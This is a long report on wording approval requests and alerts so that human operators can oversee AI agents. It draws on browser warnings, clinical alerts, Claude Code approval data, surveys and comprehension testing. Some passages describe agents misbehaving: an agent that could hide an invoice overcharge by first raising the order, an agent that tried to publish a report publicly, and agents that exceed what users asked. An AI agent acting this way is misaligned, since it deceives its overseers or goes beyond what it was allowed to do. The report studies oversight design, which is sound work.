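> Invoice 4471 is £3,180 above its purchase order. Payment is on hold. Approve the higher amount or return the invoice to the supplier by 16:00.

It already states the problem, the deadline and the choices, but an operator could still read too much into it or approve it out of habit. The four principles suggest what to add. The details below are invented.

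The flag could start with the user's restriction. If the operator had written "Never pay more than the order unless the buyer agrees" when setting up the run, the old flag would give the £3,180 difference but leave the operator to remember why it matters. Indirect evidence supports quoting the rule. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's policy from their monitor, leaving it to rely on general knowledge of which actions are sensitive, it detected 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120.

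The flag should then state the exact action. "Approve the higher amount" leaves out the total and the recipient, so the rewritten flag requests approval for a payment of £9,380 to Northgate Paper Ltd. The approval should cover only that payment. If the amount or the bank account changes afterwards, the software has to request approval again.

The consequence comes next. Northgate would receive £3,180 more than the £6,200 order allows. An operator can work this out from an invoice by simple subtraction, but the effect of a computer command can be much harder to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was an approval request that showed a command but not its effect on the files.

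Showing a command's effect outside the approval request may not be enough. In Wauters's game, the command players missed most often ran a script with the harmless name "analyze". Although the log just above the request showed that the script also sent data to an outside server, 65% of players approved it. Players also blocked 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output, which developers routinely clear. A sentence beside the buttons could reduce both kinds of mistake by stating that data would leave the computer or that the software can recreate the folder.

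The evidence should let the operator check the consequence and see how this case differs from earlier ones. Here, the extra £3,180 is a freight charge that appears on the invoice but not on the order. If the last 30 freight charges were all under £200, the flag should include that, because it gives an operator who is used to approving surcharges a reason to stop.

Finally, the flag should state what is unknown. The order record has no note that the buyer agreed to the charge, but the buyer may have agreed by email. Writing "Not approved by the buyer" would therefore claim more than the record shows. Stating what is unknown also shows the operator what to do next, so the new flag adds the option to ask the buyer.

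Ordinary software should fill in these facts from a trusted record, because the agent's own account may be wrong.

Together, these changes produce the following flag:

> The £9,380 payment to Northgate Paper Ltd for invoice 4471 is on hold and needs your decision by 16:00. Your instruction was "Never pay more than the order unless the buyer agrees", and the order allows £6,200. The extra £3,180 is a freight charge that is on the invoice but not on the order. The last 30 freight charges you approved were all under £200. We don't know whether the buyer agreed to this charge, because the order record has no note of it and nobody has checked email. You can open the invoice and order, then ask the buyer, approve the payment or return the invoice.

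This version takes about 24 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, compared with six for the original. Nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions. The extra time is easier to justify for a £3,180 discrepancy than for a £40 one, which a narrow rule could settle. In a list of many agents, the operator could see a short line such as "£3,180 over order: invoice 4471, decide by 16:00" and open it for the details.

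The effect line needs more care when an earlier step has hidden the problem. Suppose the agent had raised the order from £6,200 to £9,380 before requesting the payment. The invoice would now match the order, and a plain request to pay a matching invoice would be accurate but misleading. The flag would have to connect the two steps:

> Effect: this payment matches the order only because the agent raised the order from £6,200 to £9,380 at 10:42.

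If the agent had also split the invoice or moved the charge to another order, one sentence might not be enough. The flag could instead list the changes in sequence, with the amount before and after each one.

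## Measurements from warnings in daily use

Browsers, hospital record systems and coding agents log how people respond to messages that interrupt their own work. The logs cover far more people than an experiment can, often over months. But they seldom record whether a warning was correct, and never what the person was thinking.

### How often people click through browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often people clicked through browser security warnings, meaning they dismissed the warning and went on to the page. The data covered 25,405,944 warnings shown over about two months to Chrome and Firefox users who shared usage statistics.

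| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a fake site that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Insecure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings, although in most laboratory studies of connection warnings, most participants had clicked through. In one of those studies, 80% clicked through a slightly older version of Firefox's connection warning, but 46% of the participants later said they had felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The same motives may have biased the results of Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers.

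People heeded the more reliable warnings more often. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always true, while many connection warnings were false alarms caused by badly configured websites. This fits the theory that people comply more often when a larger share of alerts are true, but the warnings also differed in design and in the danger they described.

The gap of 37 percentage points between the click-through rates for the two browsers' connection warnings has several possible causes, some unrelated to attention. Firefox could store a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. If someone left one suspicious site and visited another nine times despite the warning, Firefox would show two warnings and record a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would show ten and record 90%. Approval rates for agents have the same problem, because a tool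 that stores approvals will record fewer of them than one that prompts the user every time.

Chrome's data also contain signs of fatigue. People clicked through 81.8% of the most common type of connection warning, which concerned an unknown certificate issuer. About half of those decisions took less than 1.7 seconds, which is enough time to read about seven words. People clicked through 57.4% of the less common warnings about expired certificates, and about half of those decisions took less than 2.7 seconds. However, a site with an unknown issuer produces the same warning on every visit, so some people may have clicked quickly because they already knew the site.

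People rarely looked for more information about a warning. They opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link on 1.6% of connection warnings and never opened Firefox's "Technical Details". Designers of agent alerts should therefore put any fact that could change the decision in the message itself.

### Separating the text from the layout

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning to find out how much of the click-through gap between the two browsers came from the warnings themselves. Click-through fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. They estimated that design, including Firefox's extra confirmation box, explained between a third and a half of the gap.

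Several popular ideas for improving warnings made little or no difference. The researchers added a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light to Chrome's warning, and the click-through rate stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the original. Removing the human figure from the copy of Firefox's warning had no effect. That copy required two clicks to proceed, but 98% of people who made the first click also made the second. The experiment couldn't show whether the text, the layout or the choice of default button made the Firefox version more effective.

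In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) tested the text separately. Chrome's old warning was titled "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and had a paragraph about certificates and operating systems. The new one was titled "Your connection is not private" and had a single sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. The text's reading level, by a standard readability formula, fell from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade.

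The new layout made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". The researchers call this opinionated design, because it steers people towards one answer even if they don't read the text. They showed four versions to users of Chrome's test releases for a month:

| Text | Layout | Warnings shown | Heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4,551 | 30.9% |
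| New | Old | 4,075 | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 4,633 | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 4,528 | 53.3% |

The new text alone added 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The grey layout added another 26.2. Nobody tested the old text in the new layout, so the layout may have worked partly because the new words were easier to understand. When Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

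Understanding improved much less. In a separate survey with 7,537 responses, people saw the text of a warning in a plain layout and answered one question. When asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let in malware or let a hacker read the email, 49.2% answered correctly with the new text and 37.7% with the old. Guessing would have given 50%. When asked what a hacker might see on a bank's website, 18% chose bank statements alone, whichever text they saw. More than 60% overestimated the risk by choosing every option on the list, including documents on their own computer.

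Steering people who don't understand a warning can be acceptable when one answer is nearly always safe. Someone who leaves a website unnecessarily usually loses little, but an operator who denies a legitimate payment may leave a supplier unpaid. A large "Deny" button could lead operators to stop more dangerous actions and also to deny more legitimate ones. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which of their warnings were true, so their results don't show whether people became better at distinguishing real attacks from harmless faults. A designer who copies the method needs to measure how often operators approve dangerous actions and how often they deny legitimate ones.

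### Why doctors override medication alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as harmful drug interactions, but doctors can usually override the alert and continue. According to *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a review and meta-analysis, prescribers override most interaction alerts even though such alerts can be useful. In a more recent review of 44 studies, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed observe that poor acceptance of alerts is often linked to alert fatigue.

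The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts complicate that explanation. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts from one Saudi hospital in 2020, of which doctors overrode 6,551 (92.2%). The most common reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended", given for 33% of overrides, followed by "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" at 27.1%. If those reasons were honest, about 55% of all the alerts led a doctor to take precautions, yet the log counts them all as overrides. Some doctors may have picked whichever reason cleared the screen fastest, and the log doesn't show which ones did.

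*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, warns against treating a clinician's override of an alert as a sign of fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. The alert may have been a duplicate, arrived at the wrong moment or concerned an exception they already knew about. The review recommends also tracking whether people could act on an alert, how quickly they responded and what happened to patients afterwards.

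The number of alerts still matters. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large hospital system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or less than five seconds per alert. The paper also cites research in which clinicians ignored up to 96% of alerts.

### When hospitals grade alerts by severity

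One response is to reserve the strongest interruptions for the most serious problems. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports how often three levels of alert stopped a prescription at a specialist hospital:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 (96.9%) |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 (54.2%) |
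| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 (1.0%) |

These percentages don't isolate the effect of the labels, because each level covered different problems. Doctors had better reasons to change a prescription that could seriously harm a patient. But the level probably had some effect of its own. The study attributes the low success rate for some problems, such as prescribing a drug for the wrong condition, to the hospital's decision to downgrade those alerts to reminders.

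Reminders made up 42% of the alerts and stopped almost nothing. Students in the laboratory similarly ignored the lowest level of graded alarms. This further supports logging an agent's low-level alerts instead of showing them.

Evidence from more than one hospital is scarce. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, found only single-site studies showing that grading alerts, requiring reasons for overrides and using software that learns which alerts to suppress were each feasible.

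### Rewording alerts at NYU Langone

*Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes trials of two alerts at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. The number of alerts in its records system had grown from 13 to 117 over five years. The hospital system randomly assigned different versions of the two alerts during ordinary care.

*Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) describes an alert that prompted nurses to order flu vaccines. Nurses accepted it only 2% of the time. The team learned from interviews that many nurses thought they needed a doctor's signature, so it added the words "RN to order. Per Protocol; no cosign required". The alert appeared 23.1 times per patient per day with the new text and 23.6 times with the old, which was not a significant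 difference. Acceptance didn't change either.

The trial may have understated the effect of the new text. The software assigned versions by patient, and almost every nurse cared for patients in both groups. Once a nurse had learned from one patient's alert that no signature was necessary, she or he could apply that knowledge to all other patients, including those in the other group.

The team then found faults that rewording could not fix. Nurses didn't realise that an alert they dismissed would return the next time they entered data. The team removed the dismiss button, so that nurses had to order the vaccine or give a reason, and alerts fell to 8.4 per patient per day. They fell to 7.3 after the team added ways to pause the alert and turned it off in places such as recovery rooms after surgery. These later changes had no randomised comparison group. The share of patients who met the vaccination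 requirement by discharge fell from 90.8% to 87.7%, then rose to 89.0%.

The other alert encouraged doctors to help patients stop smoking. Medical practices received one of three messages, which emphasised payment for counselling, medical evidence or the institution's priorities. The first round produced these results:

| Message | Accepted before the trial | Accepted during the trial |
|---|---|---|
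| Payment | 26% | 27% |
| Evidence | 21% | 21% |
| Institution's priority | 21% | 25% |

Three reports from the same institution draw different conclusions. Horwitz and colleagues named the payment message the most effective and estimated that using it everywhere would lead to 1,842 more prescriptions a year. Austrian and colleagues found that the groups had started from different baselines. After accounting for differences between practices, they found no significant effect in any of three rounds, with or without pictures. *Optimizing Provider Decision-Making with Clinical Decision Support Tools and Behavioral Nudges* (Lu, Tsuruo and colleagues, 2024) presents the institutional message as a success because its rate rose from 21% to 25%.

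The 2021 analysis deserves the most weight because it is the only one of the three that describes an adjustment for those differences. However, it can't rule out a modest effect. The odds of acceptance in one group could have been anywhere from about half to 1.7 times those in another, and no group kept the original alert for comparison.

Changing who received an alert, and when, had clearer effects. Lu and colleagues describe an alert about preventing blood clots, which originally appeared to every staff member who opened a patient's record. Sending it only to the two doctors most responsible cut the average from 1.4 alerts per hospital stay to 0.8, and 81% of patients still received timely treatment. In a later flu trial, showing the alert once on admission and then only at discharge reduced it from 2.7 times a day to 0.6, but also lowered vaccination from 11.0% to 8.9%.

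Each rewording at NYU Langone replaced one fixed sentence with another. The new text stated a rule for nurses or a motive for doctors, and was the same for every patient. The null results are good evidence that such changes have little effect, but weaker evidence about text that gives the facts of the case, such as an amount that exceeds an order or a bank account added that day.

### What Claude Code's approval rates can show

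In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's approval requests. By August, Anthropic's published figure was 97%, so rejections had fallen from 7% to 3%. People had not necessarily become less careful, since the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of users may also have changed, because Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March and opened it to everyone on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). People who switched to auto mode no longer answered most of these requests, because an automated check handled them.

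A careful reviewer would also have a high approval rate. Take the earlier example of 10,000 agent actions, 10 of them dangerous, and suppose the agent requests approval for each. Someone who reads every request and rejects only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%. At an approval rate of 97%, people reject 300 requests, at least 290 of them harmless. Those 300 might include all 10 dangerous actions or none. To assess attention, a company needs to measure how often people approve requests they should reject, as Anthropic's experiment with planted commands did.

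Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't accept everything the agent puts in front of them. A plan covers a whole task and comes before the work starts, so people have more to disagree with, and many who reject one may simply want a different approach. The higher rejection rate therefore doesn't show that a plan is a better format for catching danger.

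Users' settings provide stronger evidence that people find the requests burdensome. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. For 5% of users, the rule allowed any command. Another 43% had nearly as broad a rule, which allowed any program in a language such as Python. 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that skips approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. An approval rate leaves out the many people who stopped reviewing commands in these ways, because they neither approved nor rejected anything.

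### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. It included only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, meant a score of at least 7 out of 10. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode.

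The comparison covers only flagged sessions, which could change the result. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each type, and the software flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. At the published percentages, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would be harmful. If the software had instead flagged fewer auto-mode sessions than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions or the share it flagged, so nobody outside the company can calculate the overall rates or the margin of error.

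Users also chose their own mode, and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure, and another at the self-driving company Nuro who returns to manual review when an agent's work affects other teams. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm even if human review works well. Auto mode sessions can run for hours and include more actions that might go wrong, which puts auto mode at a disadvantage in the comparison too.

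Some of the harm counted against manual approval may also come from actions that no person reviewed. A user in manual mode can have a rule that allows any Python program, so a harmful program could run without an approval request. To attribute the harm to human review, Anthropic would need to report how many of the harmful actions a user had seen and approved.

Because of these problems, the comparison can't show that auto mode caused the difference. The finding may still be right, and Anthropic reports that the gap appeared at every severity level it tested. A fairer test would randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes and count harm in every session.

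### The case for fewer prompts

Anthropic concluded that people shouldn't have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. It made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the standard starting mode for terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code. Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

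The field data considerably support this approach. New text barely changed what Chrome users did, and the rewording trials at NYU Langone found no reliable effect. Removing faulty triggers and unnecessary recipients greatly reduced the number of alerts. The laboratory findings on habituation also suggest that people will pay less attention to even a well-written request if they see it often enough.

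Not repeating a question can also help. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016) argues that when people believe a browser warning is false, showing it again makes the browser less trustworthy and adds no protection. But if the browser remembered the answer forever, a single mistake would become permanent. A months-long field experiment compared six rules for how long to remember a decision and found substantial differences between them. An operator's approval of a supplier's new bank account could likewise expire after a set time or when the account details change.

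Automatic checking also makes errors. In the tests Anthropic published in March, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic called the change "arguably a regression" for people who had been reviewing every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

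### Why the remaining requests matter more

Removing most prompts makes the wording of the rest more important, because operators have much more reason to read each one carefully. At the March error rates, the check would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions in the earlier example, along with 40 harmless ones. About one blocked action in six would be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand if the agent requested approval for everything.

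Few of these blocks reach a person immediately. The agent first receives notice of the block and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Some actions need a person's approval in every mode, including those that match a rule the user has set to "ask". Users can also keep certain decisions for themselves. For example, an engineering manager at Garner Health configured auto mode so that it wouldn't approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

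An operator who receives one of these requests may not have looked at the task for hours. They need to know what the agent was trying to do, what the check stopped and whether anything has already happened. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. A suitable message might be:

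> The agent couldn't upload the report to the internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public website. The automatic check blocked this, and nothing was published. You can retry the upload, choose another internal location or stop the task.

If the alert were "Action blocked. How should I proceed?", the operator would have to reconstruct all of this from the log. They might tell the agent to try again without realising the website was public.

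The answer also needs clear wording, because the check uses it to decide what the agent may do next. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, but that request didn't specifically authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. For the invoice agent, a button marked "Fix Northgate's invoices" could create the same confusion. A button marked "Match invoice 4502 to order 322" would authorise only that correction, so the check would have no reason to allow a change to the supplier's bank account.

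## Interviews and surveys of people who supervise agents

Operators can explain things that logs don't record, such as why they skim a request, which facts they look for, and what makes them stop taking an alert seriously. They are less reliable when describing how carefully they read or how many errors they catch.

### How people decide what to approve

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews conducted between June and August 2026 with 18 software practitioners, 14 of whom used agents every day. The researchers then wrote a survey based on the answers. Of the 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about approval requests. The participants were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages describe this group rather than practitioners in general.

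About 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. Many looked mainly at one part of the request, with 32% checking the file it named and 25% focusing on the command or title. These respondents may miss the most important fact if the designer puts it anywhere else.

People said they looked more closely when an action could write, delete or gain extra privileges (77%) or when they hadn't expected the request (64%). Familiarity had the opposite effect. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" as the agent kept making similar requests.

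Almost all participants (98%) were more willing to allow read-only access, yet 62% said they would never give an agent sensitive data. These answers can conflict because an agent may expose a secret just by reading a file. Operators can see that risk more easily in an alert that says "Read the bank details of 340 suppliers" than in one that says "Read suppliers.csv".

Developers also use shortcuts to judge finished work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so the habit may be more or less common elsewhere. The habit is still a good reason for a status report to list what the tests covered.

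### Stated care and observed behaviour

In the survey of practitioners, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. Some may read only the risky requests closely. Still, both figures are hard to reconcile with Claude Code's approval rates of 93% and higher, and with the testers who refused fewer than 14% of dangerous commands. These were different groups of people, so the gap doesn't show how much anyone exaggerated. To measure that, researchers would need to survey operators and record the same operators' clicks.

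For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. How carefully developers review code is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they review approval requests.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more requests, so knowing about incidents probably doesn't itself make people careless. But the result doesn't support the idea that general warnings about agents' dangers will make operators read each request.

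Inattention is a problem in surveys of this kind too. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and discarded 380, most of them because people had finished too quickly. Five submissions came from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models.

Even attentive operators may not know why they dismissed an alert, so the reason they give may be plausible but not the real one. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of a security operations centre, a team that watches computer networks for attacks, judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right 83% of the time but seldom gave a correct justification.

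Interviews are a good way to find out which facts operators look for, what words they use, and why they believe they ignore alerts. A designer has to observe operators at work to learn whether they catch errors.

### What operators want to know about an action

The practitioners wanted to know whether an agent's action matched their request, whether they could undo it, and what had happened afterwards, as well as whether the agent had permission.

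An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something its user never wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, but the agent changed other projects too. In the survey, 67% said they were less likely to approve an action that didn't fit the task.

Concern about undoing an action was clearest with deletions, which made 69% more reluctant to give permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests show whether the user can reverse the action and how. The invoice agent could cover both points like this:

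> You asked the agent to match the March invoices. It now plans to delete 14 duplicate supplier records, which you didn't ask for. You can restore deleted records for 30 days.

The software that keeps the records has to supply the last sentence, because a false promise of recovery would be worse than no promise. Even a true promise might make operators approve more readily, and a survey of preferences can't measure that effect.

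Once an agent had acted, 58% wanted a lasting record of its activity and 46% wanted to see what it had accessed. But 42% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. They seem to want a record they can search when something goes wrong rather than more text to read as the agent works. The survey by Wu and colleagues found similar wishes. More than half of the answers about what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy included limits, visibility or a way to reverse actions.

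The interviews also showed that the word "Deny" is ambiguous. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but carried on with the task. The practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had meant to set. The agent may have applied each refusal to a single command when the practitioner was rejecting the whole approach. Two buttons would separate these meanings: "Don't delete these 14 records" and "Don't delete any supplier records during this task".

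### Labels that promise more control than they give

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and examined five commercial agents. Five of the proposed systems predict permission rules from the task or its context instead of asking users for them. Six let users write rules in everyday language. Others offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never", or require labels or code. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

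The commercial agents did better on later changes but often hid who was making the decision. The results below are from May and June 2026.

| Agent | What the user could set | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder | Old sessions kept the permission, and the app had no way to withdraw it |
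| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action | Users couldn't approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without the permission that chat mode required |
| Codex | Automatic review, off by default | The setting covered every tool in the session |

"Needs approval" is the most instructive case for wording. Under that setting, an automatic reviewer sometimes approved actions on the user's behalf, and users couldn't turn it off without blocking the tool. Someone who chose the setting and saw no request would reasonably conclude that the agent had taken no action that needed approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but the same label on payments would lead operators to rely on a safeguard that might not be there. "Ask me, unless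 the automatic check approves" is longer but describes what the software did.

The researchers could test these products only from the outside. The products also change quickly, and current versions may behave differently, so a company should check its own agents by choosing each setting and watching whether the promised request appears.

### Alerts that are correct but useless

Security analysts' work is much like that of an AI agent's operator. Software flags an event, and they decide whether it matters. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven operations centres. The title comes from one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. Survey answers varied widely; one respondent found one real threat in 100 alerts, and another found 50 in 200.

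Many of the alarms that analysts call false are technically correct. The study separates false alarms, where the event never happened, from "benign triggers", where it happened for a legitimate reason. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale set off a false alarm because "drop table" is also a command that attackers use against databases. Alerts about outdated versions of Java were benign triggers, because the software really was outdated and many companies had chosen to keep it.

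A better detection rule would stop the furniture alarms, while the Java alarms need a record that the company has accepted the risk. If an operator can only click "Dismiss", the designer can't tell which fix is needed. An alert about a payment to a new bank account could instead offer the choices "This account isn't new" and "The account is new and we've confirmed it".

Analysts also explained why they lost respect for some alarms. Commercial tools often gave only one generic sentence and didn't show the detection logic, so analysts had to work out the reason from raw data. They valued alarms they had designed for their own organisation, partly because they knew what each one meant. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that alarms should, among other things, be explainable and include local context. Without that context, analysts once investigated a customer's missing Friday traffic before realising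 that the customer didn't work on Fridays.

Better descriptions wouldn't remove every needless alarm. Some analysts who worked for outside clients passed on doubtful alarms because they feared fines or looking incompetent. An agent's monitor could produce too many flags for the same reason, if its supplier expects blame for a missed danger but none for an interruption. The analysts' experience applies less well to untrained operators, since analysts handle alarms for a living and can often inspect the underlying data.

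### What people asked of the screen and the job

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who were new to oversight. In four workshops, 12 students and researchers with grading experience supervised an AI system that had marked student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check two exercises of 41 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading everything by hand, but found this inefficient and frustrating.

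Afterwards, the participants designed their own screens on paper. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers to focus on important cases. Three groups wanted confidence scores. A member of the remaining group said they would begin with the system's least confident grades, "where they need me most". That strategy works only if the least confident grades are the most likely to be wrong.

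Two groups removed the option to accept or reject each answer and kept only a button to finish the task, because judging every answer drew them back into grading. Operators infer their job from buttons as well as words. An "Accept" button beside each of the 180 invoices the invoice agent checked would encourage an operator to redo the work or click through the list. The agent's approval requests still need a choice because the work can't continue without one.

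Participants also wanted to know what they were responsible for, to do something useful for the students, and to discuss odd answers with colleagues. Some designs included reminders to take breaks or stop after a set time. One group wanted a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared. Faas and colleagues caution that a human-like or animal character could make overseers less critical.

The workshops can't show whether any of these features would help people find errors, because the designs were never built. The participants also had never done oversight work, so they could describe the frustration of the first 20 minutes but couldn't say how boring the work becomes after six months.

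### Whether better messages can protect the operator

Mitchell and colleagues are mainly concerned with the later months of supervision, and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task get less practice at it, so they gradually become worse at judging whether an agent has done it well. Frequent approvals also encourage quick, habitual decisions. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents, they may reward confident messages that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

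Some parts of the argument have more support than others. Research on automation has long linked lack of practice to poor intervention, and newer studies report weaker critical thinking among people who use AI heavily. Much of that newer evidence comes from tasks such as writing essays, not from supervising agents. The feedback loop through training is a plausible hypothesis, and the paper calls it a potential loop.

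Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs would solve the problem, but they note that tired people may not examine an explanation, that it may be wrong, and that it can make the reader less willing to reconsider a conclusion. They suggest making operators think before they approve, for instance by having them record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

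This may offer only modest protection. In the randomised trial with 50 analysts, participants who had already made a choice often switched when the agent disagreed. But the trial tested advice during an analysis, not approval requests, so the two situations aren't fully comparable.

Messages can also direct a skilled reader to the right evidence. Passi and Singh recommend "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, meaning a few cues that reveal a problem while someone can still act. In their fieldwork, a biologist checked an analysis of walking flies by looking at two lines on a graph, one for each front leg. The lines should rise and fall alternately, so a glance could reveal an error. But the graph could look normal even when every label was attached to the wrong video frame, and only someone who knew how flies walk could use it.

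A message for the invoice agent also depends on the operator's knowledge. "The delivery date fits order 322 better" will mean little to a clerk who has forgotten how deliveries and orders normally match. Better wording can save that clerk time but can't restore the skill. To restore it, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and an end to targets that reward volume over scrutiny. A finance department could have each operator reconcile a few invoices by hand every month and leave them enough time to phone suppliers.

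## How to test a wording before and after release

A designer can test a wording in five steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Ask real operators what the message means.
2. Compare it with another wording that gives the same facts.
3. Have operators use it in long sessions in which most requests are harmless.
4. Slip known dangerous requests into operators' normal work.
5. Release it to a few operators at a time and monitor what they do.

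No standard prescribes this sequence for AI agents. The sequence combines practices from safety symbols, nuclear control rooms and airport X-ray screening with the recent experiments on approval requests. A wording that fails an early step needs rewriting before it goes through the later ones. Passing an early step doesn't show that the wording will keep working, because an operator who understands a message on first reading may have stopped reading it by the hundredth.

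### Asking operators what the message means

ISO's *Graphical symbols* (ISO 9186-1, 2014) describes how to test whether people understand a symbol. Each person sees the symbol with a note or photograph of where it would appear, and answers in writing, "What do you think this symbol means?" If the symbol calls for a response, they also write what action they should take. People can write "Don't know". Nobody sees two designs for the same meaning, and the order of the symbols varies from person to person. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

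To test an agent's message, the designer needs to ask readers three questions: what has happened, what are you being asked to do, and how sure is the system? For the rewritten flag about invoice 4471, a correct reader would answer that a £9,380 payment is on hold because it exceeds the order, that they can ask the buyer, approve the payment or return the invoice, and that nobody knows whether the buyer agreed to the extra charge. A reader who answers "the buyer refused the charge" has read more into the message than it contains. People should answer in their own words, since a list of options would hint at the right answer, and whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which wording each person saw.

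ISO 9186-1 sets no pass mark, so the organisations that adopt symbols choose their own. A common international mark has been about two-thirds correct. Under ANSI Z535.3, the part of the American safety-sign standard that covers symbols, a symbol passes if at least 85% of answers are correct and no more than 5% are critical confusions, which are answers that could lead someone into danger. The 85% mark suits agent messages better, because a sentence should be easier to understand than a picture without words. ANSI Z535.3 recommends testing at least 50 people, but if 43 of 50 answer correctly (86%), the true share could still be anywhere from about 74% to 93%.

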